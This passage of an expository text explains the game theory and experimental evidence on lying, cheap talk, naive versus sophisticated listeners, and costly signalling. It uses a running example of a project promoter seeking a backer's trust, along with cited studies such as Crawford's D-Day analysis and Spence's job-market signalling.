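In another version, the promise cost 3 to send. Hardly any defectors paid, but only about half the cooperators did, and the cooperators' average earnings fell to 26.8. So when some people already dislike making false promises, charging for a promise can stop too many sincere people from making one.

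### The cost of exposure

A manipulator who doesn't mind lying may still fear exposure. If the costs of lying are again spread evenly between 0 and 15, and a manipulator who wins trust by lying has a one in ten chance of exposure, with a penalty of 15, the expected penalty is 1.5. Even if the backer trusted every claim, a manipulator would now lie only if his cost was below 7.5, rather than 9. Half of the manipulators would then lie, which is just few enough for the backer to trust everyone who makes the claim.

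The evidence that people respond to the risk of exposure is mixed. *Dishonesty under scrutiny* (van de Ven and Villeval, 2015) added an observer to Gneezy's game. Senders lied just as often when the observer learned who they were or could tell the receiver about the lie. However, the observer's interests were aligned with the sender's, so senders may not have expected the observer to think badly of them. A promoter could react differently in front of people who stand to lose from the lie.

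Being caught harms some liars more than others. Jordan, Sommers, Bloom and Rand (2017), in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, suggest that people dislike someone who condemns a wrong and then turns out to commit it because the condemnation misled them about his own conduct. Someone who complains about people who waste energy, for example, gives the impression that he saves it himself.

In their studies, people took condemnation as a sign of the speaker's good conduct, and found it more convincing than a direct statement such as "I don't waste energy". They also judged a hypocrite more harshly than someone who lied directly about his own behaviour. But they did not think badly of people who condemned a wrong while admitting to it themselves. Admitting to an unrelated wrong did not help in the same way. People therefore minded the false impression rather than the gap between words and deeds.

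A promoter who attacks profiteers implies to the backer that he isn't one. If she later finds that he took an excessive fee, his reputation will probably suffer more than if he had said nothing about other people's greed. But if nobody can check his fees, a manipulator can use the attack to look good with little risk to his reputation.

### When people talk the benefits down

Fear of looking like a hypocrite can also distort what people say. *Denial and Alarmism in Collective Action Problems* (Foerster and van der Weele, 2018) models two people who could each contribute to a project that benefits both. Each has a private hint, good or bad, about the size of the benefit. Each also knows whether he is willing, meaning that he cares enough about the project to contribute when it looks worthwhile. Each tells the other whether his hint was good or bad, with no direct penalty for either answer,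 and then sees whether the other contributes. Each wants the other to think he is willing.

If people care little about their image, someone willing to contribute reports a good hint whether or not he has one, since this might persuade the other person to contribute. Foerster and van der Weele call this alarmism. Listeners expect it, so they ignore the report.

If people care enough about their image, a false good report becomes risky, because someone who praises the project and then contributes nothing looks like a hypocrite. Willing people therefore report their hints about the project's value truthfully. Unwilling people never contribute, and they report a bad hint even when they have a good one, so that they may pass for willing people who thought the project wasn't worth the money. Foerster and van der Weele call this denial and show that this pattern of truth and denial occurs in every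 equilibrium where reports affect contributions.

Suppose that half of all people are willing, and that before any hint the expected benefit is 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only a willing person with a good hint gives a good report, so a good report raises the expected benefit to 0.67. After a bad report, the listener should lower her estimate only to 0.44, because two thirds of the people who give one are unwilling and would have given it whatever their hint. If everyone were truthful, a bad report would lower the estimate to 0.33.

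Foerster and van der Weele (2018), in *Persuasion, justification and the communication of social impact*, tested this with 228 people in Amsterdam. A sender drew a card indicating whether a donation to the charity GiveDirectly would have any effect. The card was right two times out of three. The sender then used a coloured card to report good or bad prospects to a receiver, and both decided whether to donate. An effective donation gave the charity €15 and left the donor with €5, while anyone who didn't donate kept €10. In the private version, nobody else saw the sender's decision. In the public version, the sender told the receiver their decision and might later have to stand up and announce both the report and the decision to the whole room.

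About half the participants always reported honestly. In the private version, more than 40 per cent of senders exaggerated the prospects at least sometimes, although they earned nothing from the receiver's donation, so they resemble the well-meaning exaggerator. In the public version, senders gave fewer good reports and were more likely to donate after giving one. Receivers were about 40 percentage points less likely to donate after a bad report, so senders who tried to protect their image could cost the charity money. *Casting Doubt* (2021), the published version of the study, also reports evidence of both exaggeration and downplaying.

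A manipulator who needs a backer's money can't easily talk down his own project. The backer is more likely to hear that the project is useless from other people the promoter has asked for money, and they may be looking for an excuse not to pay. The promoter's own praise is more credible if he gives it in front of people who will see whether he puts in any money himself.

### Wordings that leave a way out

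A speaker who dislikes lying can often mislead without lying. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, defines a lie as a statement with an accepted meaning that the speaker believes to be false, and deception as leading the listener to beliefs further from the truth than some other message would have. By these definitions, a promoter can deceive the backer with a true but incomplete statement, or with words too vague to be true or false.

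Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder (2019), in *Malleable Lies*, studied lying on the British television show *Golden Balls*. In its final round, two contestants talked, then each secretly chose to split or steal a jackpot often worth thousands of pounds. If both split, they shared it. If only one stole, that person took everything, and if both stole, they got nothing. Almost anyone could be expected to say something friendly before choosing.

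Turmunkh and colleagues sorted the statements by whether they were explicit ("I will split") or implicit ("I'm not a greedy person"), and by whether they were unconditional or conditional ("I'll split if you do"). Contestants who made implicit or conditional statements were less likely to split. They propose that people who planned to steal preferred words they could later defend as true. A contestant who said "I'll split if you do" and then stole could say that he hadn't expected the other to split. Wording was correlated with cooperation, but the data don't show that getting a contestant to use firmer words would have made him cooperate.

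The backer can ask the same two questions about what the promoter tells her. She also needs to ask whether anyone could find out if it were false.

| What the promoter says | What would show it to be false | The way out |
|---|---|---|
| "I will take no fee or salary from this project." | A payment to him in the accounts | Payments to a relative or another company he owns |
| "I will publish the accounts on 1 March." | No accounts on that day | Almost none, though the accounts could be incomplete |
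| "I'll put in my own money if others do." | Others pay and he doesn't | He can say that too few others paid |
| "I'm not the sort of person who does this for money." | Hardly anything | He has promised nothing about what he will do |
| "Everyone will benefit." | Someone who clearly loses by the project | He can point to benefits that are indirect or still to come |

A sincere optimist can have good reason to hedge. If he doesn't know what the building work will cost, he may say "if the price holds", and he might refuse to guarantee that everyone will benefit. But he decides for himself whether to take a fee or publish the accounts, so he has less reason to hedge about those. The backer can ask him to say plainly what he will do about both, in person and in front of people who would mind if he broke his word. Making such a promise is harder for a manipulator who dislikes lying or fears exposure,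 but one who doesn't mind lying and expects nobody to check can make it as easily as a sincere promoter.

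## How the sophistication of the audience changes what is credible

People profit from empty claims, though they could not if every listener asked who else would have made the same claim. Crawford describes the case of Henry Blodget, a Merrill Lynch analyst who rated internet shares from 1 (buy) to 5 (sell). According to the American regulator's case against him, he gave no internet share a 4 or a 5 between 1999 and 2001. While the bank was seeking business from a company called LifeMinders, he rated its shares 2 for the short run and 1 for the long run. He kept that rating in public as the price fell from $22.69 to $5 or less, while telling colleagues by email how bad he thought the shares were. He later paid millions of dollars in fines and was barred from the securities industry for life.

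Investors could have worked out that the analyst's position would lead him to praise the shares whatever he thought of them. A sophisticated receiver reasons this way, asking which types of sender would have sent the message and updating accordingly, while a naive receiver takes the message at face value.

In the running example, if promoters can lie without penalty, a naive backer trusts everyone who claims to be acting for the common good and loses 5 on average, while a sophisticated backer refuses them all and gets 0. If three in ten backers are naive, the claim still earns a sincere promoter 1.8 on average and a manipulator 2.7, so both have reason to keep making it. The other seven backers' refusals don't protect the naive ones, because manipulators make the claim anyway.

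Sophisticated backers can protect naive ones if lying is costly. Suppose again that manipulators' costs of making a false claim are spread evenly between 0 and 15. In equilibrium, backers trusted the claim five times in six and half the manipulators lied. If three backers in ten now trust everyone, the other seven can keep the overall rate at five in six by trusting the claim about 76 per cent of the time. Half the manipulators still lie, and a naive backer breaks even. Once more than five backers in six are naive, the sophisticated ones can no longer fully offset the naive ones' trust. If 95 per cent are naive, 57 per cent of manipulators lie, and a naive backer loses 0.7 on average per promoter.

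### Why the Allies pretended to aim at Calais

*Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) proposes an explanation for successful deception. Its leading example is the fake army that the Allies displayed before D-Day. The table gives the Allies' payoff, and the Germans lose whatever the Allies gain. The number a is greater than 1 because an undefended Calais was worth more to the Allies than an undefended Normandy.

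| | Germans defend Calais | Germans defend Normandy |
|---|---|---|
| **Allies attack Calais** | 0 | a |
| **Allies attack Normandy** | 1 | 0 |

If both sides reason perfectly, the Allies' message makes no difference. The Allies attack Calais with probability 1/(1 + a) and the Germans defend it with probability a/(1 + a). With a = 1.5, the Allies attack Calais 40 per cent of the time, the Germans defend it 60 per cent of the time, and the Allies' expected payoff is 0.6.

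Crawford then supposes that some players on each side follow simpler rules. Some Allied commanders are liars, who announce Normandy because they expect the Germans to believe them. Others are truth-tellers, who announce Calais because they expect the Germans to assume the opposite of what they hear. Both kinds attack Calais, since it is the bigger prize and they expect the Germans to defend Normandy. On the German side, believers defend the place the Allies announce, and inverters defend the other one. The remaining players on both sides are sophisticated, meaning that they know how common each kind is and take account of the other side's sophisticated players.

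Suppose that 40 per cent of Allied commanders are truth-tellers, 30 per cent are liars and 30 per cent are sophisticated. Of the Germans, 40 per cent are believers, 20 per cent are inverters and 40 per cent are sophisticated. These shares are invented, and a is still 1.5.

A sophisticated Allied commander does best to announce Calais and attack Normandy. Believers and sophisticated Germans both defend Calais, so he gets a payoff of 1 with probability 0.8. If he announced Normandy and attacked Calais, he would get 1.5, but only against believers, for an average of 0.6.

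The sophisticated Germans have good reason to defend Calais whichever message they hear. When they hear "Calais", the sender is more likely to be a truth-teller who will attack there than a sophisticated commander who won't. When they hear "Normandy", the sender is a liar who will also attack Calais. They lose 0.3 on average, far less than the 0.75 that believers lose. Their reasoning is correct, even though they lose to every sophisticated Allied commander, the less common kind of opponent. In the same way, a backer who knows that 80 per cent of promoters are sincere is right to trust them, but will still sometimes lose 20.

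The conditions for this outcome follow from the payoffs. Let B and R be the shares of believers and sophisticated players among the Germans, and T and S the shares of truth-tellers and sophisticated players among the Allies. If believers outnumber inverters, a sophisticated commander announces Calais and attacks Normandy when

S < aT and aB < B + R.

Under the first condition, sophisticated Germans still defend Calais after hearing "Calais". Under the second, the commander prefers the smaller prize, Normandy, which he can win from both believers and sophisticated Germans. If aB is greater than B + R, there are so many believers that he does better to announce Normandy, attack Calais and win the bigger prize from believers alone. If inverters outnumber believers, a commander who plans to attack Normandy announces Normandy, because that message misleads more people.

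When there are enough sophisticated players on both sides, nobody can exploit the believers. This requires sophisticated players to make up at least a/(1 + a) of the Allies, while believers and inverters each make up no more than 1/(1 + a) of the Germans. With a = 1.5, these limits are 60 and 40 per cent. The sophisticated Allies then attack Normandy often enough that the chance of an attack on Calais is 40 per cent after either message. The sophisticated Germans choose where to defend so that, across all types of German, the chance that Calais is defended is 60 per cent after either message. A believer loses 0.6 on average whichever place he defends, which is what every German would lose if the Allies could send no message.

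### The ladder of reasoning

Crawford's simple players use what economists call level-k thinking. In an unfamiliar game, people tend to start from a naive picture of the other player and work out the best response to it. Some go a step further and respond to a player who has reasoned in this way, but few take many steps. Crawford argues that with messages, the starting point is the literal meaning, even when the message comes from an enemy.

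Both players can climb a ladder of this kind when a promoter claims that he wants to benefit everyone. At the bottom, a literal listener believes him. One step up, a manipulator makes the claim because he expects her to believe it. A listener who expects this gives the claim no weight. A manipulator who expects her to discount it looks for something she will still believe, perhaps admitting that he also hopes to make a little money. A listener who anticipates this discounts the admission too.

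When claims are about the size of the benefit, each step can be expressed as a number. A promoter whose project is worth 0.40 wants the backer to spend 0.45. He names a higher figure the more he expects her to discount it. The table shows how much she spends.

| | She believes the figure | She subtracts 0.05 | She subtracts 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **He says 0.40** | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| **He says 0.45** | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
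| **He says 0.50** | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The backer spends the right amount only if her discount matches the promoter's exaggeration. She overspends if she stops reasoning one step too early, and if she reasons one step too far, she undervalues the project, which hurts a truthful promoter most. A promoter can also exaggerate too much. If he says 0.50 to a backer who believes him, he gets more than he wanted.

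Crawford also describes an experiment by Brocas, Carrillo, Camerer and Wang (2014) on a related mistake, failing to ask why somebody is making an offer. Two players could each bet or pass. If either passed, both got 10. If both bet, they got the amounts in the table, which depended on which of three equally likely states had occurred.

| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | 25 | 5 | 20 |
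| **Player 2** | 0 | 30 | 5 |

Player 1 learned whether the state was C, and player 2 learned whether it was A. If player 2 knows that the state is B or C, she might think that betting pays 17.5 on average. But the bet only counts if player 1 bets too, so she should ask when he would. In state B, he knows only that the state is A or B. He should realise that she would never bet in A, where she gets 0, so the bet could only go ahead in B, where he gets 5. He should therefore pass. The bet could then only go ahead in C, where she would get 5, so she should pass as well.

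Equilibrium theory predicts that nobody will bet, but half the participants did. Their choices fell into groups that matched one, two or three steps of reasoning, and another group whose choices made little sense. A backer makes the same mistake if she judges a promoter by the average of all promoters, when sincere promoters are busy elsewhere and most of those who approach her are manipulators.

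### Deceiving with the truth

A listener who expects a lie can be misled by the truth. Crawford cites an example from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*. The defeated general Cao Cao can flee by the easy main road or the awful Huarong Road. His pursuer Kongming waits in ambush on the Huarong Road and lights campfires there. The fires give away Kongming's real position, but Cao Cao has read that a strong army should feign weakness and a weak one should make a show of force. He takes the fires for a bluff, chooses the Huarong Road and runs into the ambush. Crawford suggests that Kongming was reasoning one step ahead of Cao Cao.

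A promoter might deceive a rival developer by telling the truth. Suppose the promoter wants a plot of land for himself and knows that the rival distrusts everything he says. He truthfully tells the rival that it is the best plot in town. If the rival takes this for a ploy and stays away, the promoter has deceived him by Sobel's definition, because silence would have left the rival with more accurate beliefs.

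In an experiment published in 2009, Matthias Sutter looked for people who deceive by telling the truth. He used a game like Gneezy's, in which a sender tells a receiver which option pays the receiver more, and asked senders whether they expected the receiver to follow the message. Many who told the truth expected the receiver to choose the other option, and Sutter argues that this should count as deception. Researchers who count only false messages will therefore underestimate how many people are trying to mislead.

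By this standard, a sincere optimist who tells a cynical backer the truth is not deceiving her, even if she concludes the opposite, because he hopes she will believe him. But cynicism can hurt her as much as credulity. If 80 per cent of promoters are sincere, a backer who treats every claim of public benefit as proof of greed misses an average gain of 4 each time. She would do better to ignore the claim than to infer the opposite from it.

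### How naive listeners inflate the claims

Naive listeners also change what speakers say to everyone else. In *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) study a speaker who addresses many people at once and cares about their average response, as a share analyst might. A fraction α of the listeners is naive. Lying does not itself lower the speaker's payoff, and he wants the average response to exceed the truth t by the bias b.

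In the equilibrium they find, he overstates the truth by b/α. The sophisticated listeners subtract this and learn t exactly, while the naive ones believe the full figure. The average response is therefore

α(t + b/α) + (1 − α)t = t + b,

which is just what he wanted. Suppose the promoter's bias is 0.05 and a quarter of his backers are naive. He exaggerates by 0.20, the naive backers spend 0.20 too much, and the others spend the right amount. If only a tenth were naive, he would exaggerate by 0.50. The fewer people he can fool, the more he has to fool each of them to get the same total.

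This equilibrium requires that there be no upper limit on what the promoter can claim. *Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) restores a limit and considers a single backer, who is naive with probability α. Below the limit, the promoter still exaggerates by b/α, but for a different reason. With a bias of 0.05 and a one in four chance that the backer is naive, he exaggerates by 0.20. If he added another 0.01, a sophisticated backer would spend slightly more, which he would like, but a naive one, who is already spending 0.15 more than he wants, would go further past his ideal. Weighted by their probabilities, the gain is about 0.0007 and the loss about 0.0008, so he does not exaggerate further. The promoter's belief that the backer might be naive therefore limits his exaggeration, as a cost of lying did in Kartik's model, even if the backer is in fact sophisticated.

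When the benefit can't exceed 1, promoters with the best projects have little room to exaggerate, so they all claim 1 or very close to it. The table applies Ottaviani and Squintani's formulas to a bias of 0.05.

| Chance that the backer is naive | Usual exaggeration | Projects that share the top claim | Typical error if sophisticated | Typical error if naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.05 | those above 0.95 | – | 0.05 |
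| 50% | 0.10 | those above 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 25% | 0.20 | those above 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| 0% | no fixed amount | all those in the same category | 0.13 | – |

Sophisticated backers benefit from the presence of naive ones, because they can learn a great deal from a claim aimed partly at naive backers. But naive backers are worse off when some backers are sophisticated, because the promoter exaggerates more when he expects his claims to be discounted. Teaching some naive backers to be sceptical can therefore harm both those who remain naive and those who were already sceptical. Before D-Day, by contrast, having enough sophisticated players protected everyone. Because teaching scepticism can do harm, Ottaviani and Squintani prefer measures that reduce the speaker's bias, such as cutting the links between experts and the interest groups that sponsor them.

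Kartik and colleagues make a related argument about banks. If all investors were sophisticated, a bank's bias would only make its analysts less informative, so the bank would have reason to separate its research from its other business voluntarily. If some investors are naive, the bank profits from misleading them and may not separate the two unless a regulator forces it to.

Oddly, a backer who is certain to be naive does better than one who is certain to be sophisticated, with a typical error of 0.05 rather than 0.13. By believing the promoter, the naive backer in effect lets him decide how much to spend. This serves her well because he knows the true benefit and wants to spend only slightly more than she does. It would not work with a manipulator who wants as much money as possible whatever the benefit.

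If few listeners are naive, there may also be an equilibrium in which the speaker doesn't inflate the figure but reports only a broad category, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. But this is implausible because it requires sophisticated listeners to interpret an unexpectedly low figure as a sign that the truth is higher than they thought. Ottaviani and Squintani also describe a 2005 paper by Chen that adds a few speakers who always tell the truth. As naive listeners become rarer, the equilibrium in that model approaches the most informative one in Crawford and Sobel's.

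### One claim, several audiences

A promoter often speaks to people who want to hear different things. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in 1989 that a second audience can make cheap talk either more or less credible.

Suppose a developer is also thinking of joining the project, but only if the promoter intends to make as much profit from it as he can. The developer's support is worth 2 to a sincere promoter and 12 to a manipulator. If the promoter can speak to the backer and the developer separately in private, he tells the backer that he is doing it for the town and the developer that he is doing it for the money. Both types of promoter have reason to do this, so neither listener learns anything.

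In a public meeting, the promoter has to choose one claim for both listeners. If they believe him, a sincere promoter gets 6 by saying he is acting for the town and 2 by saying he is acting for the money. A manipulator gets 9 by saying he is acting for the town and 12 by saying he is acting for the money. Each type does best by telling the truth, so both listeners can believe what they hear, even though neither claim is harder to make than it was in private. This result depends on how much each type values the developer's support. If it were worth only 8 to a manipulator, he would tell the meeting that he was acting for the town.

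A claim that is credible in private can also lose its credibility when a second audience hears it. Suppose the project is either small or large, and the promoter gets 3 if the backer spends the right amount for its size and 0 if she does not. In private, he has no reason to mislead her. Now suppose a bank is also listening, and it lends only to large projects. The loan is worth 4 to him. If his project is small and both listeners believe what he says, he gets 3 by telling the truth and 4 by calling it large. He would therefore call every project large, so neither the backer nor the bank can learn its size from him.

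The backer should therefore find out who else is listening and what they would like to hear. If the promoter says the same thing to charity donors and profit-seeking investors, he has made himself less appealing to one group than he could have been. If he speaks to the backer alone, she doesn't know what he has told the others.

In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov report some experimental evidence that adding a second receiver changes communication between the sender and the first. They compared games with one and two receivers, varying how far the receivers' interests conflicted with the sender's. With either number of receivers, senders conveyed more information in games that had a separating equilibrium than in games whose only equilibrium was babbling.

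### What people say and believe in experiments

In laboratory versions of Crawford and Sobel's game, people tell more of the truth than the theory predicts. Ottaviani and Squintani discuss an experiment by Cai and Wang (2006) in which a sender saw a number and reported it to a receiver. When their bias was large, senders chose the highest message, 9, in 57 per cent of cases. Even so, receivers chose higher actions on average after higher messages. As in the models with naive listeners, the highest messages were less informative than the low ones, and these patterns persisted with practice.

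Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2010) based their experiment on the Blodget case, and Crawford describes the results. The sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent a message from 1 to 5, and the receiver then chose an action from 1 to 5. The receiver wanted the action to match the true number. The sender wanted it to exceed the true number by 0, 1 or 2, depending on the version.

With no bias, senders told the truth and receivers believed them. With a bias of 2, the only equilibria are babbling ones, in which receivers ignore the message and choose 3. But senders still sent higher messages when the true number was higher, and they mostly lied in the direction that would benefit them if receivers believed them. Receivers acted on the messages and on average chose numbers that were too high. With a bias of 1, senders again told more of the truth than in the most informative equilibrium, and receivers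 were again too trusting. The link between the true number and the receiver's action weakened as the bias grew, as Crawford and Sobel's theory suggests.

The ladder of reasoning fits these results well. With a bias of 2, a sender who expects to be believed reports 3 when the truth is 1, 4 when it is 2, and 5, the top of the scale, when it is anything higher. His messages are inflated, but a receiver can still learn something from them. A sender who reasons one step further reports 5 every time.

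Crawford's account assumes that lying doesn't in itself make the sender worse off, whereas the experiments on truth-telling suggest that many people dislike it. Either could explain the extra honesty. A dislike of lying doesn't explain the receivers' mistakes as easily, because they chose higher numbers than were best given the messages senders actually sent. They seem to have known that senders exaggerated but to have underestimated how much. A backer may therefore need to discount a claim by more than feels right to her.

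Senders can exploit naive receivers with vague statements as well as false ones. Deversi reports an experiment in which senders could disclose a range instead of an exact figure. Suppose a promoter whose project is worth 0.40 says the benefit is "between 0.40 and 1". A sophisticated backer reasons that if it were worth 0.50, he would have said "between 0.50 and 1", so she concludes it is worth about 0.40. A naive backer may take the middle of the range, 0.70. Senders in the experiment left the top of the range open like this, which systematically misled some receivers. When senders had to be precise, they disclosed less, but receivers learned more overall, and the naive ones benefited most. A backer can ask for a single figure and be wary of a promoter who won't give one.

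### Whether credulity dies out

People who keep losing money might learn, or copy others who do better. *When Less is More* (Vieira and Fontanari, 2025) models where this would lead. A sender sees the result of a coin toss and reports it truthfully or falsely, and a receiver either believes the report or assumes the opposite. The receiver wins if she gets the right answer, and otherwise the sender wins. Players sometimes copy someone in the same role who has just done better, and are more likely to do so when the difference in payoff is large.

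In an infinitely large population, the strategies cycle. When most receivers are believers, liars do well and multiply. When most senders lie, receivers do better by disbelieving, so believers become rarer. Truth-tellers then gain, because the truth misleads receivers who disbelieve it. Once truth-tellers are common, receivers do better by believing again.

In a finite population, chance eventually ends the cycle, leaving every sender with one strategy and every receiver with one. Vieira and Fontanari simulated this 100,000 times for each setting and found that the side with less at stake was more likely to win. In large populations, it almost always wins. Players with more at stake copy one another faster, so they settle on a single strategy sooner. The other side can then adopt whatever beats it. If all the receivers have become believers, for example, the senders who lie do best and take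 over.

This looks bad for backers, because a backer loses 20 by trusting a manipulator instead of refusing him, while the manipulator gains only 9. But every sender in the model wants to mislead, so the model leaves out the sincere promoters whom backers would gain by trusting. It also assumes that players can see how others in their role have done, but people who have lost money to a manipulator often keep quiet about it.

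Thinking about whether to believe somebody also takes effort. Song, Shen and Han (2025), in *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation*, give this effort a price. In their model, pairs of players can promise to help each other and then decide whether to do so. Two players who help each other get 1 each, and two who don't get 0. If only one helps, the helper loses r and the other gets 1 + r. There are four kinds of player:

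- unconditional cooperators, who promise to help and always do;
- conditional cooperators, who promise to help but do so only if the other player has promised too;
- plain defectors, who promise nothing and never help;
- false promisers, who promise to help and never do.

Conditional cooperators and false promisers pay a reasoning cost, because they have to think about what the other player will do.

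When anyone can meet anyone and players readily copy successful strategies, cooperation collapses. Conditional cooperators can avoid plain defectors but not false promisers. If thinking doesn't reduce a player's payoff, the false promisers take over. If thinking reduces it by 0.1, the false promisers drive out the cooperators and then lose to the plain defectors, who don't help either but avoid the penalty because they don't pretend.

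The result changes when players deal only with their neighbours. Song and colleagues placed 40,000 players on a grid, each with four neighbours, and found that cooperation did best when thinking had a moderate cost. With r set at 0.2, false promisers dominated when thinking was free. At costs up to about 0.14, some conditional cooperators survived alongside both kinds of defector. Between about 0.14 and 0.26, unconditional cooperators survived too, and the false promisers died out once the cost reached about 0.16. Above about 0.27, plain defectors took over.

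Cooperation benefits when reasoning about other people takes moderate effort, because the effort burdens false promisers as well as the people who guard against them. A manipulator has to work out what each backer wants to hear, while a sincere optimist can just say what he thinks. But the benefit appears only when people deal with the same few neighbours, and a promoter who can move to a new town each year is closer to the case where cooperation collapses.

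## What a display costs each type

A promoter who can't convince a backer by talking may do something expensive instead, such as putting his savings into the project. How much the backer can learn from this depends on whether a manipulator would also find it worth doing. This condition comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), in which an employer can learn from a degree that an applicant is able, even if the applicant learned nothing useful on the course.

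Suppose employers pay graduates 10 more than other people, and the effort of a course is as bad as losing 6 in pay for an able student and 12 for a less able one. The able student gains 4 by graduating and the less able one would lose 2, so only able students graduate, and employers are right to pay them more. If the course were easier, and the effort equivalent to losing 4 and 8, both would graduate and employers would learn nothing from the degree. If it were harder, and the effort equivalent to losing 11 and 22, neither would graduate. A display therefore separates two types only if the wrong type would lose more by copying it than he would gain by being believed, and the right type loses less by making it than he gains.

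Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2025) explain in *Undermining Mental Proof* that the types can differ in what a display costs them or in what they gain from it. With the degree, the gain is the same but the costs differ. With an expensive ring, every suitor pays the same price, but one who hopes to stay for life gains more from buying it than one who plans to leave in a month.

### The handicap principle

Biologists faced a similar question about peacocks' tails and other showy displays. In 1975, Amotz Zahavi proposed that these displays make it harder for a male to survive, and that females can judge his quality by how well he bears the burden. His handicap principle holds that signals must burden the signaller to be reliable, and that the waste itself makes them convincing. Hurd (2010) recounts in *Honest Signaling* that theorists such as John Maynard Smith were very sceptical. The idea gained wide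 support only after Alan Grafen's 1990 mathematical model, in which a showier display burdens a weak male more than a strong one.

Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2023), in *The trade-offs of honest and dishonest signals*, argue that Grafen misinterpreted his own model. The males in it are honest because a weak male would lose more than he gained by exaggerating. This condition doesn't determine how much the signal costs an honest male. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, show that an honest signal can have any cost in equilibrium, including no cost at all, and can even benefit the sender however the receiver responds.

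A deposit can work this way. Suppose the promoter leaves 10 with a solicitor, who will give it to charity if an audit finds that he has taken the backer's money for himself. If the audit is reliable, a sincere promoter gets his deposit back and has paid nothing. A manipulator who took the money would lose 10 to gain 9. That threat is enough to deter him, but only if the auditor can recognise misuse.

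*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) tested the idea with people playing a signalling game. Honesty appeared in every version where the balance of costs and benefits depended on the sender's type, whether the honest signal was costly, free or profitable.

The critics want biologists to abandon the handicap principle. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, call it erroneous, and according to the 2023 papers, theorists have refuted it. Hurd is more cautious, noting that the cost that stops an animal from exaggerating looks just like a handicap, even when no honest animal incurs it. He thinks arguing about the name is of limited use. On either view, the backer should ask what it would cost a manipulator to copy a display, because what a sincere promoter spent on it does not answer her question.

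### Why a motive is harder to show than an ability

An able student finds a course easier than a weaker student does, and a large toad can croak more deeply than a small one because of the physics of sound. But a well-meaning promoter usually finds it no easier than a manipulator does to sign a cheque or work late, so the backer has to rely on a difference in what the two types gain.

In the running example, that difference favours the manipulator. Her trust is worth 6 to a sincere promoter and 9 to a manipulator, so the manipulator is willing to pay more for it. The table shows which types would pay a flat fee if paying it were enough to win her trust.

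| Fee | Sincere promoter | Manipulator |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 6 | Pays | Pays |
| Between 6 and 9 | Doesn't pay | Pays |
| More than 9 | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay |

There is no fee that only sincere promoters would pay. If the backer asked for 5, both types would be willing to pay, so the odds that a promoter was sincere would still be even and she would refuse. If she asked for 7, only manipulators would pay, and she would lose 20 by trusting anyone who did. Raising the fee to test a promoter's commitment would therefore drive away the sincere ones.

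### Giving up the profit

The backer can do better by looking at what each type hopes to get from the project. Suppose the gains divide as follows.

| | Profit | Other gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sincere promoter** | 1 | 5, from the good the project does | 6 |
| **Manipulator** | 7 | 2, from the influence it brings him | 9 |

Now suppose the promoter signs away all his profit in a contract the backer can enforce. This costs the sincere promoter 1 and the manipulator 7. The backer's trust is then worth 5 to the sincere promoter and 2 to the manipulator, so the sincere promoter is now willing to pay more for it.

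A manipulator would still give up his profit to gain the 2 in influence, but the backer can screen him out by adding a fee between 2 and 5. If the fee is 3, a sincere promoter who gives up his profit and pays it comes out 2 ahead, while a manipulator would end up 1 behind. Only sincere promoters accept these terms, so the backer can trust everyone who does. She gains 5 on average per promoter she meets, the most any test could bring her.

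All fees in this range are equally good for the backer, even if none of the money reaches her, but the sincere promoter wants the lowest one possible. He keeps almost 3 of his original 6 if the fee is just above 2, and almost nothing if it is just below 5.

A promoter who takes no money from a project may still want the power, contacts or fame that come with running it. If this influence is worth 5 to the manipulator, the test fails. Once both types have given up their profit, each values the backer's trust at 5, so any fee that deters the manipulator also deters the sincere promoter. If influence is worth 6, a fee between 5 and 6 would attract only manipulators. The backer could ask the promoter to give up control as well, but this may hurt a sincere promoter who needs control to make the project do good. The same difficulty arises when a company caps its investors' profits.

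Manipulators may also differ in how much they value influence. Suppose their values are spread evenly from 0 to 5. If the promoter must give up his profit and pay a fee of 4, one manipulator in five will accept. The probability that a promoter who accepts is sincere is 1/(1 + 0.2), or about 83 per cent, above the backer's threshold of two thirds. She gains 3 on average per promoter she meets. With a fee of 2.5, half the manipulators would accept and she would only break even.

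Hurd compares this sort of signal to $20 bills in a city where 5 per cent of them are counterfeit. People can go on accepting the bills as long as they treat each one as worth $19.

### When some backers trust words alone

The backer may not need to charge a fee if some other backers are naive. Suppose a share n of backers trust anyone who claims a good motive, and the rest trust only promoters who give up their profit. A promoter must decide publicly whether to give up his profit before he knows which kind of backer he will meet.

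A manipulator who keeps his profit wins over the naive backers alone, for an average of 9n. If he gives it up, every backer trusts him, but he gets only 2. He therefore keeps his profit when

9n > 2, or n > 2/9.

A sincere promoter gets 6n on average by keeping his profit and 5 by giving it up. He therefore gives it up when

6n < 5, or n < 5/6.

When the share of naive backers is between 2/9 and 5/6, sincere promoters give up their profit and manipulators do not. For example, if three in ten backers are naive, a manipulator expects 2.7 from words alone, more than the 2 he would get by giving up his profit. A sincere promoter expects only 1.8 from words alone, so he gives up his profit and gets 5.

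This comes at the expense of the naive backers, who still lose 5 on average per promoter, while the sophisticated backers gain 5. Manipulators have no reason to copy the display as long as they can earn more from backers who don't ask for it.

If only two backers in ten are naive, a manipulator gets 1.8 from relying on them, so he would rather give up his profit and get 2. The sophisticated backers then need to add a fee of more than 0.2. If nine in ten are naive, even a sincere promoter prefers to keep his profit, because words alone bring him 5.4. Nobody gives up his profit, so the sophisticated backers cannot identify the sincere promoters.

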